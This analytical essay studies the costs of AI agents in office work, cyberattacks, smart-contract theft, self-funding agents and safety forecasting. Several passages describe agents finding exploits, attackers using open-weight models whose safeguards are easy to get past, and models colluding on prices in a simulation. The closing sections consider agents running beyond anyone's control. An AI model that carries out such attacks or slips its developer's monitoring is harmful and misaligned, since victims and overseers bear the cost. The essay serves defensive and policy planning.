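The people who build AI tools are mostly programmers, so they may have automated the work they know best. Adoption within OpenAI provides a partial test. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's legal, finance and recruiting departments moved most of their AI use to Codex later than other departments, around April 2026, but then switched much faster. The departments belong to the same company, so different token prices are unlikely to explain the delay. Lawyers may have needed time to learn from the engineers, or Codex, which OpenAI first designed for software, may have taken time to become useful for legal work. Stronger models could also explain the late but rapid switch.

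Differences between industries also fit this explanation. In August 2025, one in four American businesses in the information sector told the Census Bureau that they used AI, about ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants. By December 2026, about a quarter of all businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms used it, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. These surveys cover all uses of AI, including chatbots, so they don't show which industries let agents work alone.

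Software is also easy for agents to access, because a company's code is usually kept in one place, in a form they can read and change. A plan for winning back a large customer, by contrast, may depend on old emails, a sales database and something an account manager remembers from a conversation. Anthropic found that tasks with longer outputs, which tended to be more complex, also had longer inputs. Across tasks, a 1% longer input was associated with only a 0.38% longer output. A company may have to spend heavily on collecting and organising information before a cheap agent is useful.

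Regulation matters for prescribing, where Utah had to approve the pilot. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between coding and most office work, because nobody needs a state's permission to have an agent write a product description. Product descriptions are also quick to check and rarely do serious harm, yet all marketing, business and journalistic content made up under 5% of the business traffic in Anthropic's 2025 sample. If quick checks and small losses were enough, such writing might have a larger share. Companies may need far more code than product descriptions, or people may prefer writing with a chatbot to delegating the whole job.

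Regulation and familiarity with AI can't easily explain why agents at OpenAI succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involve writing serving code. The people who do this work are at the same company, under similar rules and with access to the same agents. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of how much effort checking takes, because writing serving code may just be harder. It also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they may delegate a hard task because the result is easy to check.

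An experiment that changed one cost at a time would give better evidence. A large employer could give some teams a discount on inference and others extra reviewers, then compare which new tasks each group delegated to agents. If the discount had little effect and the extra reviewers had a large effect, that would support the view that checking is the main constraint.

Comparing some existing jobs could also help separate the possible causes. Reconciling accounts against bank statements is easy to check, but most of the people who do it are not programmers. Legal drafting has plenty of published text for training, but a lawyer may need hours to find a mistake. If agents spread through accounts departments well before law firms with similar access to the technology, ease of checking would look like a more important cause than training data. Counting tool calls and tokens wouldn't be enough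 to show this, because a firm that reconciles ten thousand short statements could use fewer of them than a firm that drafts one long contract.

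## Fraud and attacks: uses where failure costs the operator little

An employer who deploys an agent has to catch its mistakes or pay for them. Criminals mostly avoid both expenses. If an agent tries to break into a thousand companies and fails at 999, its operator loses only what the failed attempts cost to run, while the company it does break into and that company's customers bear the damage. The price of inference should therefore matter more to attackers than to employers, unless something else limits what attackers can do.

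### The attacker's break-even

An attack is worth attempting when the expected gain per attempt exceeds the cost per attempt:

p × (G − h) > c + d.

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G is the amount a success brings in, and h is the cost of turning it into money the attacker can spend, for example by negotiating a ransom or paying a launderer. On the other side, c is the inference cost of an attempt, and d is every other cost of an attempt, including the risk of arrest. The formula includes neither the victim's loss nor the cost of review.

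Suppose a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and costs $500 to collect, and each attempt costs $1 for inference and 50 cents for everything else. The fraudster breaks even if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The unreviewed office task described earlier, where an error cost $5,000, needed a success rate of about 98%. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the fraudster breaks even with one success in 2,500 attempts. Free inference would lower that only to one in 3,000, because the other costs remain.

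Cheaper inference doesn't reduce the cost of collecting the money either. In the example, a victim who would yield less than $500 isn't worth attacking at any token price. Collecting also takes people's time. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an American firm that agreed to pay a ransom in October 2026. According to Guy Segal, head of the security company Sygnia, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the firm to wait. If so, the gang already had more successful attacks than it could collect on, and cheaper attempts would have earned it no more in the meantime.

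Detection, lack of skill and limited access to models can also hold attackers back. Defenders who notice an agent can block it, which lowers p, and police may trace the operator, which raises d. Setting up the agent also takes skill. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests or close accounts, but it has no such control over an attacker who runs an open-weight model.

Attackers have an advantage because they can easily check whether an attack worked. David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that an attacker's problems are largely technical. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an intrusion clearly succeeds or fails, and that automated tools handle such a clear signal well.

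A thief can drop methods that bring in no money, but the operator of an influence campaign can't easily tell which posts change minds and may keep paying for ones that nobody reads. If a comment costs a tenth of a cent and one in 100,000 changes somebody's mind, each success costs $100. In October 2026, OpenAI described campaigns whose cheap output often drew little attention. Cheaper text does little for such campaigns because they lack an audience.

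### Thefts from smart contracts

In a study Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much it costs to attack smart contracts and how much money the attacks could steal. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. If its code has a flaw, a thief may be able to take the money directly, so a simulated attack gives a fairly good idea of what the flaw is worth. The researchers ran GPT-5 once on a simulated copy of each of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws.

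The agent found two exploitable flaws. The scan cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract, and the two thefts would have brought in $3,694, or about $1.30 per contract. An operator would have made $218, a 6% return, before any cost of cashing out.

That profit is small enough for other conditions to reverse it. The table changes one at a time.

| Case | Inference | Takings | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
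| As measured | $3,476 | $3,694 | $218 |
| The agent misses the less valuable flaw | $3,476 | about $2,500 | about −$980 |
| Cashing out consumes half the takings | $3,476 | $1,847 | −$1,629 |
| The agent finds the more valuable flaw at its peak | $3,476 | about $20,000 | about $16,500 |
| Inference is ten times cheaper | $348 | $3,694 | $3,346 |

The more valuable flaw was worth about $2,500 when the researchers tested it in October 2025, but it could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. The return also depends on luck. If such scans find two flaws on average, about 41% of scans will find one or none.

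Other people were looking at the same contracts. Someone unconnected with the study rescued the money that the first flaw put at risk, and a real attacker used the second to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it. Cheaper scanning is also available to rivals, and only one attacker can take the same money. The simulated profits therefore overstate what each attacker would earn if many ran the same scan.

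Lower inference prices have their clearest effect on small targets, because the cost of scanning a small contract partly protects its owner. Xiao and colleagues started with 23,500 contracts that met their other conditions and excluded the 20,651 with less than $1,000 of liquidity (money available for trading the contract's token). Scanning those as well would have cost about $25,200. At the same success rate, the agent would have found 14 or 15 flaws, and each would have had to yield $1,738 to cover the cost. Few contracts that small could have yielded that much. If inference were ten times cheaper, $174 each would be enough.

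Xiao and colleagues also expect costs to fall because newer models use fewer tokens per successful exploit. The median fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models, and they conclude that an attacker gets 3.4 times as many successes for the same budget. That follows only if failed runs become shorter too. In the GPT-5 scan, only two of 2,849 runs succeeded, so at the average cost per run, saving 70% on those two would have reduced the bill by less than $2.

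For large targets, the agent's ability matters far more than its price. On one contract in the researchers' benchmark of past thefts, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus found more of the money exposed to the same flaw. That $2.4 million difference is far larger than any plausible difference in their inference costs.

Such large sums also make the study's best-known trend unreliable. Over a year, simulated takings doubled every 1.3 months to reach $4.6 million, counting only contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. But two of the 19 contracts that agents exploited accounted for 92% of the total value, so an agent's score in dollars depended mostly on whether it could exploit those two. The other 17 were worth about $22,000 each.

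### Moving on to the next target

In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) studied the cost of finding flaws in ordinary software. They gave four agents the same ten open-source projects, each with a known defect, and counted a success if the agent produced an input that crashed the program. Three of the agents used the same open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and differed only in the software around it. One succeeded on all ten tasks at $0.86 each. The other two succeeded on five, at $4.21 and $9.87 per success.

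Even the highest of these figures is far below the $1,738 per success in the smart-contract scan. Crashing a program is much easier than stealing money, but the larger difference is that every project in Lu and Chen's test contained a defect, whereas a real attacker also pays for attempts on targets that have none. If only one project in a thousand had a defect and each attempt cost $0.86, a success would cost at least $860.

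Spending more on the same target didn't reliably help. Lu and Chen tested four add-ons meant to make the agents more efficient. The agent succeeded both with and without the add-on, and cost less with it, in only 39 of 160 comparisons. One add-on nearly tripled an agent's total bill, from $21.06 to $58.22, while its successes fell from five to two. They ran each combination only once, so chance may explain part of this. In the smart-contract study, extra attempts at the same contract still helped, but less than they had a year earlier, because newer models needed fewer tries to find the best approach.

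Attackers can often avoid this problem by switching targets. An employer who needs a particular bug fixed has to keep paying as retries concentrate on the hard cases, which is what made later successes so expensive in Huang's analysis. A thief who fails at one company can try another with the same average chance of success, so the cost per success stays near C/R. Spies who want documents from one ministry can't switch, so their costs should rise with the difficulty of the target, much as an employer's do.

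Attacks that need many steps depend more on the model's ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks where an agent must complete a chain of steps. By mid-2026, the best models could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats*. The institute estimated that the length of the operations they could reliably complete was doubling about every five months. Such gains should lower the cost per successful long attack more than price cuts of the same proportion would, as they do for long tasks in Ord's models.

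On December 1, 2026, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two models had just solved the institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Cutting the price of a model that always failed would not have produced this result.

### The autumn of 2026

On September 22, 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 24, however, Chismon and two colleagues described a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI agents, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

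The attackers used software designed for testing a company's own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said the agents were fast, searched thoroughly and cost little to run. The NCSC also found them noisy and easy to detect, but warned that this might not last.

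Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to breaches, insure against them or sell related technology. Most reported large increases in incidents in October 2026, and many put the rise at 30% to 100% over either a year earlier or the rest of 2026. Sygnia's count tripled, and Cisco's was more than double its 2026 average. Booz Allen Hamilton recorded 27% more incidents than in October 2025, while Sophos and Huntress saw no change.

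These figures don't measure the number of attacks. A company that Sygnia turned away would probably have called its competitors, so one breach could produce several requests for help. The firms also sell protection against the threat they describe, which gives them a reason to exaggerate it. But that can't explain why some of them reported no increase. Incidents that responders worked on are also less likely to be counted twice than requests are.

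Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notices of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, a full month would bring about 1,600, at least eight times the spring figure. Breach notices rarely show what tools the intruder used, though people attribute many of these attacks to AI. Companies that share a supplier may also each report the same breach.

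### What the same prices do for defenders

Defenders can buy the same models, and using them can cost defenders less. The owner of a smart contract could have scanned it for $1.22, while an attacker had to spend $1,738 for each flaw found. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told Expert Insights that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares agents with the attack tools that became widely available in the 2000s, which serious defenders also adopted for their own testing. RUSI expects the worst disruption to come before defenders adapt.

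The scan looks less worthwhile when every owner has to pay for one. Protecting all 2,849 contracts would cost $3,476 in inference, the same as attacking them, and would prevent $3,694 in thefts. The average owner would spend $1.22 to remove an expected loss of $1.30, leaving 8 cents, enough for about two seconds of a reviewer's time at $150 an hour. An attacker needs a person only for the two contracts where the agent succeeds, while defence may need someone to arrange the scan and read the result for every contract.

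For a larger contract that holds $1 million and has the same chance of a flaw, the expected loss is about $700, enough to pay for nearly five hours of review. Victims also often lose more than thieves gain, since a stolen database may sell for little but take a company months to recover from. Cheap agents should therefore help well-funded organisations defend themselves, but leave small ones exposed to attackers who can now afford to target them.

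After someone finds a flaw, the contract's owner also has to repair it. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the owners of two vulnerable contracts for free, but the developers of the first did not answer, and the researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second. Neither owner repaired the flaw in time.

Even organisations with staff to make repairs have to be careful, because a bad repair can take down the system it was meant to protect, while a failed attack usually leaves the attacker no worse off. Chismon argues that a person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it. For example, a fix that takes an administrator two hours at $75 an hour and has a 1% chance of causing a $20,000 outage costs $350 on average, however cheaply an agent found the flaw. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports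 that the rush to patch flaws found by AI seems to have caused some of the outages that worried American policymakers that autumn.

Chismon suggests starting with safer tasks, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. As in ordinary business, agents are deployed first where mistakes are easy to reverse. Unfortunately for defenders, mistakes in the repairs that would stop an attack are often hard to reverse.

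The speed of a response also depends on people, and cheaper tokens won't quickly supply more experienced responders or make boards decide faster. Sygnia turned away as many victims on a single day in October as in the first half of the year. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier, but its billable hours rose 23%, so each incident took more work. In Japan, security experts blamed slow decisions inside organisations for letting damage spread, according to News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*.

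The NCSC says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw, so defenders had an affordable way to find the weaknesses behind these attacks. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, told Computer Weekly that companies mostly try to behave rationally. The two views are compatible, because a company that bears only part of the loss can save money by leaving a known weakness in place. Breaches in Japan exposed about 260 million personal records in roughly half a year, and the people in those records had no say in how much the companies spent on security.

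Defenders could end up better off if fewer old weaknesses remain. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the brush. CyberScoop describes the hope that organisations that repair their old systems will be more secure afterwards. That depends on whether they remove weaknesses faster than new software adds them, and whether the smallest organisations can afford the repairs.

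### Cost, ability and access

Falling prices don't explain the timing of the rise well. At Roodman and Bye's average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost of a given ability falls by about a third in two months, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 50% more attempts. But prices had presumably been falling over the summer too, without a comparable rise in attacks.

Over a year, the same budget would buy 13 times as many attempts, but few of the firms in the Reuters survey reported a rise in breaches close to that. Better defences may have stopped some of the extra attempts. Inference may also have already been too small a part of attackers' costs for its price to matter much, or attackers may have lacked the people to use more of it.

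Access probably changed more abruptly, because ready-made software let people with modest skills direct an agent through a whole attack. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the agent found a way in after 90 minutes with only rudimentary instructions from its operator. Such agents remove much of the need for skilled labour, a saving that token prices don't reflect. Loui also said that attackers were succeeding with older open-weight models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, so a commercial provider's refusal won't necessarily stop them.

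Because those models were older, advances at the frontier probably didn't cause most of the October rise. Ability still matters, because price is irrelevant until a model is good enough. When a cheap model first becomes good enough to run an attack, attackers gain a new ability and a lower price at once, and nobody can say precisely how much each contributed to the result. The resellers are similarly hard to classify, because attackers may use them to save money, to avoid identity checks, or both.

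AI may also have contributed to the rise in Japan by removing the language barrier that once protected Japanese companies, as News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues. This could explain why Japan was hit so hard, but not why the rise began that autumn, since AI models could already translate Japanese well years earlier.

Cost explains more about which organisations attackers chose. The NCSC describes agents that search exhaustively for familiar weaknesses, which is worthwhile only if each search is cheap. At Rapid7, another of the firms Reuters surveyed, incidents in October were up 41% on a year earlier, but the number of severe ones stayed level. Low prices would produce this pattern if they led to more attempts on weakly protected targets, though other firms may have seen a different pattern.

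The largest thefts need another explanation. On October 29, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. For that sum, even a one-in-a-million chance of success would justify spending $6,000 on an attempt, so the price of inference is very unlikely to have prevented such a theft before.

Sorting breach records by the size of the victim would help to separate these explanations. If attackers are pursuing targets that weren't previously worth the trouble because inference is now cheap, breaches should rise faster at small organisations than at large ones. Breaches at small organisations should also keep rising as inference prices fall, even in months when attackers gain no better models or software.

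## Agents that would have to earn their running costs

Employers, criminals and AI developers all pay for the agents they run. An agent without a sponsor would have to pay its own bills, and would stop running when its money ran out. The cost of inference might therefore protect people from AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. That protection depends on how much such an agent could earn, and on whether somebody would pay for it anyway.

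### The self-funding condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider what an AI system would need to keep itself running without human involvement. Over a chosen period, such as a week, it has to satisfy

expected income ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failures and retries.

The break-even condition for an agent without a sponsor resembles an employer's, except that the agent needs customers. An employer gains from an agent that does $1,000 worth of work for $100, but an agent without a sponsor goes broke if nobody buys the work. It has no reviewer to pay, but its mistakes reduce its income through refunds and lost customers.

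An agent that meets the condition on average can still run out of money, because its bills arrive every day and its income may not. Suppose an agent costs $100 a day to run, including failed attempts, and has a one in twenty chance each day of receiving $2,400. It earns $120 a day on average, for an average profit of $20. If it starts with $1,000, it can last ten days without a payment. The chance that no payment arrives in those ten days is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

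The agent can also run out of money later. Let r be the chance that its balance ever falls $100 below today's level. A day without a payment is enough to cause that. A day with a payment raises the balance by $2,300, and it then has to fall by $100 twenty-four times. So

r = 0.95 + 0.05 × r^24,

which gives r = 0.9837. An agent with enough money for n days eventually runs out with probability r^n. The table also shows what happens if the running cost halves and income stays the same.

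| Starting reserve | Chance of ever running out at $100 a day | Chance at $50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 85% | 40% |
| $3,000 | 61% | 7% |
| $6,000 | 37% | 0.4% |
| $10,000 | 19% | 0.01% |

An agent that received $101 every day would make a profit of $1 a day, a twentieth of the average for the agent with irregular income, but it would never run out of money. For the agent with irregular income, cheaper inference raises the average profit from $20 a day to $70 and makes the reserve last twice as long. But someone has to provide that reserve, so even a profitable agent would probably need a sponsor at first.

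There is little evidence on whether real agents meet the condition. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report that an agent earned about $200 in a week from some 2,000 blog posts. They also cite an operating cost of about a dollar an hour for the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5, or about $168 for a week of continuous running. The difference would be about $32 a week, but the two figures come from different systems, and one good week is weak evidence about later weeks. Qu and colleagues note that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's income and costs together.

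### Simulated and real businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, created the best-known simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and handling refund demands. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and even the best models have made only a small fraction of that.

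In a competitive version, three models ran rival vending machines on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, or about $31 a day, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A year of decisions might use as many tokens as one of Fable 5.2's attempts on *OWE-Bench*, which cost $105. If so, inference would cost about 1% of the balance. However, the models began by coordinating their prices, which real competitors may not legally do, and the simulation supplied the customers.

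Real customers have been much harder to find. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, AI models come up with their own business ideas and try to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales.

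Among eight of the businesses that Andon Labs lists, the four that sold something lost more than the four that sold nothing. Their losses ranged from $104 to $503, compared with $18 to $95 for the others. Astra's $89 loss included $65 of advertising. The remaining $24 had to cover all other expenses for more than three days, so either its agents did very little or the figure leaves out much of their inference costs.

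Three days is too short to judge a new business, and many businesses run by people would also have lost money by then. The rules banned cold outreach too, which made customers harder to reach. Still, at Astra's rate of loss, $1,000 would last about 36 days, so a business like this would need to find customers within about a month.

Businesses that have been open for longer have also struggled. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café takes in. Ten customers spending $6 each would bring in $60, which would hardly cover coffee and rent even if the tokens were free. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a similar account of a shop with no customers. An earlier AI-run vending machine went bankrupt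 after journalists talked it into giving away its stock. Cheaper inference would reduce these businesses' losses, but it would not bring in customers or stop them from cheating the agent.

### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work is a better test of earning power, because clients already pay for it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers' past work, including 3D models, architectural plans and audio editing. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean price was $632.60. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

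In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best result had risen about sixfold. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with a previous record of 4.2%. Import AI (2026) gave the top result as 16.1% when it first came out, a difference of about one project. More capable models have appeared since, so the current best is probably higher.

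Some of the improvement came from spending more. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original limit was $30 of inference per project. The newer tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The agents in these tests also had better software, including a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

The published prices allow a rough estimate of what each agent would earn per project attempted. Manus's six successful projects were worth $1,720, or $287 each, less than half the mean price of $633. The lower estimate below assumes other agents' successful projects also pay $287 each, and the higher one assumes they pay the mean.

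| Agent | Projects completed | Spending limit per project | Income per attempt, lower estimate | Income per attempt, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $30 | $7 | $16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $18 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $24 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $45 | $100 |

Fable 5 would cover its inference costs if it spent less than $45 to $100 on an average attempt. That is plausible, because the organisers set the limits so that most attempts would finish below them. Manus would have had to keep its average below $7 to cover its own.

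These estimates assume that the agent always finds another client, even though about five in six of its deliveries aren't good enough. It would soon lose its reputation unless it could tell which work was good enough to deliver. The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge that might have helped, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. An agent that used such a judge to plan its budget would expect nearly three times its real income.

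Mazeika and colleagues combine prices and costs in one measure, the percentage by which agents reduce the total cost of all 240 projects. But when an agent fails, they count only the freelancer's price and leave out what the agent spent. Fable 5 failed on 84% of the projects, and an agent without a sponsor would have to pay for all of those failed attempts itself.

Prices would also fall if many agents could do the work. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $200 for a logo that an agent can make for $5 of inference. The client can rent the same model for $5, so an independent agent couldn't keep charging $200. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow kind of work, or only some of the time, and that falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable. But lower costs will make work profitable only if the income from it doesn't fall as fast. The tasks that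 agents do most reliably are also the ones that clients can most easily give to their own agents.

### Do compute bills limit dangerous agents?

Cost could act as a safeguard because an agent can do nothing without computing power, which someone has to provide. A paying customer usually wants a particular result and checks it, which limits how long the agent can work unobserved. An agent working for itself would avoid that supervision but would have to pay for its own failures. The plans that worry safety researchers most might take a person weeks to carry out, and agents often fail at tasks of that length.

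The strength of this argument depends on the agent's 50% time horizon. At the earlier price of $17.60 of inference per human hour, one attempt at a 160-hour plan costs $2,816. Under the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7, an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds about once in 2,500 attempts, which costs $7.2 million per success. An agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds about once in six, which costs $17,500. If reports that recent models complete week-long tasks are right, agents went from roughly a five-hour horizon to a 40-hour one in about a year, and the cost per success fell about 400-fold without any fall in the price of a step.

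Both figures are extrapolations and could be far too low or too high. They rest on the assumption that the agent can start again after each failure as if nothing had happened, which is reasonable for a software task but not for a plan that people would oppose once they noticed it. On the other hand, agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes other work that would take a person hours. Outside software, the time a plan would take a person may therefore be a poor guide to its cost.

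Open-weight models weaken the safeguard further. At a dollar an hour, running an agent for a year costs $8,760, and models this cheap may be able to do a dangerous task one year that they couldn't do the year before.

A person may also be willing to pay an agent's running costs. A hobbyist might spend a few thousand dollars out of curiosity, and Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents as open-ended experiments. For a government, even a hundred agents running continuously at a dollar an hour would cost only $876,000 a year. Sponsors already spend such sums on ordinary work: $876,000 is also the list price of what OpenAI's median researcher would use in a year at October's rate of $2,400 a day.

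An agent that runs on its developer's own hardware does not have to earn its running costs, because the developer pays them. The amount may be too small for the developer to notice. For example, 0.001% of Anthropic's estimated quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure is nearly $100,000. If such an agent pursued goals its developer did not intend, neither its income nor the price of tokens would limit it, so the developer would have to rely on monitoring and access controls.

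### Where cost is a constraint

| Scenario | Who pays | How much inference cost constrains it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with no sponsor that runs for months | The agent, from its income | Strongly at present |
| An agent with a starting fund but no income | Whoever provided the fund | Limits how long it runs |
| A hobbyist's experiment | One person | Limits its size more than its existence |
| Large-scale fraud or intrusion | The criminal | Weakly, once attempts pay for themselves |
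| A government operation | The government | Hardly at all |
| An agent inside an AI company | The developer | Not directly |

Running costs are most useful as a safeguard against agents that have to support themselves for a long time. They protect much less against harm that happens quickly, because an agent with $1,000 that costs a dollar an hour to run could operate for almost six weeks without earning anything.

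Even agents without sponsors currently seem to be held back mainly by a lack of customers. That barrier could disappear without any fall in token prices if agents became good enough at finding and keeping customers. Falling prices alone might not remove it, because they also make it cheaper for customers to do the same work with their own agents.

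## Cost curves as a forecasting signal for safety planning

Some harmful uses of agents are already possible but still cost more than they would bring in. Safety planners could track falling costs to anticipate when such a use might start. They would measure an agent's current cost per success at the task, estimate how low that cost must fall for someone to profit from it, and project from the current trend when it will fall that far.

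### From a cost gap to a date

Let C be the inference cost per success today, and V the most that an operator could spend on inference per success without losing money. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, it will be C/f^t after t years. It reaches V when f^t = C/V, so

lead time in years = ln(C/V) / ln(f).

A 100-fold gap closes in 1.8 years if costs fall 13-fold a year, the average rate Roodman and Bye measured. It closes in 4.2 years if they fall 3-fold a year. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical attack that costs $50,000 per success today. The slowest rate is the one Zhu found for average token prices.

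| Operator | Most they could spend per success | Gap | 13-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $50,000 or more | None | Now | Now | Now |
| Criminal gang | $5,000 | 10-fold | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| Lone fraudster | $500 | 100-fold | 1.8 years | 4.2 years | 8.7 years |
| Petty thief | $50 | 1,000-fold | 2.7 years | 6.3 years | 13.0 years |

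A rough estimate of V is good enough. If a planner gets the fraudster's takings wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by about three months when prices fall 13-fold a year. An error in the rate of decline matters far more, and the price studies disagree about that rate.

The formula can also show when to start preparing. If replacing vulnerable computer systems takes two years, the work has to begin while the attack still costs 169 times too much to be worthwhile, assuming costs fall at the fastest rate, or nine times too much if they fall 3-fold a year.

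### Tasks that no agent has completed

The formula gives no date for a task at which agents always fail, because the cost per success is infinite and no rate of decline makes it finite. METR notes the same limit in a review of ways to measure agents, where the spending needed to reach a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score.

Failed tests set a lower bound on the cost per success. If an agent fails 100 attempts at $50 each, the testers can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 3% of the time, so a success would cost at least $1,700. For an operator who could spend $500, the price would have to fall more than threefold, which would take almost six months even if prices fell 13-fold a year. But those six months are not a safe margin, because a new model that succeeded in one attempt in ten at the same $50 would bring the cost to $500 on the day it came out.

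Partial progress can give some earlier warning. The UK's AI Security Institute scores agents on one of its simulated networks by 32 milestones, so testers can record what it costs to reach each one before any agent completes them all. Progress through the milestones would suggest that a first full success was getting closer, but wouldn't reliably predict when, because the last few steps may be the hardest.

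### How well cost trends have predicted other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of extrapolation on cost and production records they collected for 62 older technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past date, they fitted several formulas to the data available then and compared the forecasts with what happened.

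Two simple rules forecast costs well. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two rules give almost the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it usually does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors are also highly correlated, so their agreement gives a planner little extra reason to trust the forecast.

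Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They assume that the logarithm of the cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If K is the size of a typical yearly shock and the forecaster has m years of data, the typical error in the log cost t years ahead is roughly

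K × √(t + t²/m).

The t under the root comes from future shocks, and the t²/m from error in the estimated trend, which is larger when the record is short. Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. They found that errors grew with time much as predicted, once they allowed for shocks that partly carried over from one year to the next.

They also worked through an example that amounts to a lead-time calculation. Solar modules were getting about 10% cheaper each year, and an imaginary competitor cost a third as much but wasn't getting cheaper. Solar should match its price after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years. With their values for solar (K = 0.15 and 33 years of data), the typical error in that forecast equals almost six years of progress in either direction.

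Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. The fastest in their sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year, so a 13-fold annual fall is far outside the range they studied. If the pattern still held at that rate, K for AI would be between about 1 and 2, depending on which of their fitted curves one extends. With three years of data, a forecast that a 100-fold gap will close in 22 months would have a typical error of 8 to 16 months. That is precise enough to rule out waiting five years to prepare, but too imprecise for planning defences month by month.

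These tests also cover only technologies that were already getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because the data showed no significant improvement. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) points out that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, and that nuclear power has become more expensive. AI inference is clearly getting cheaper, but human review may not be, so a planner should extrapolate their costs separately.

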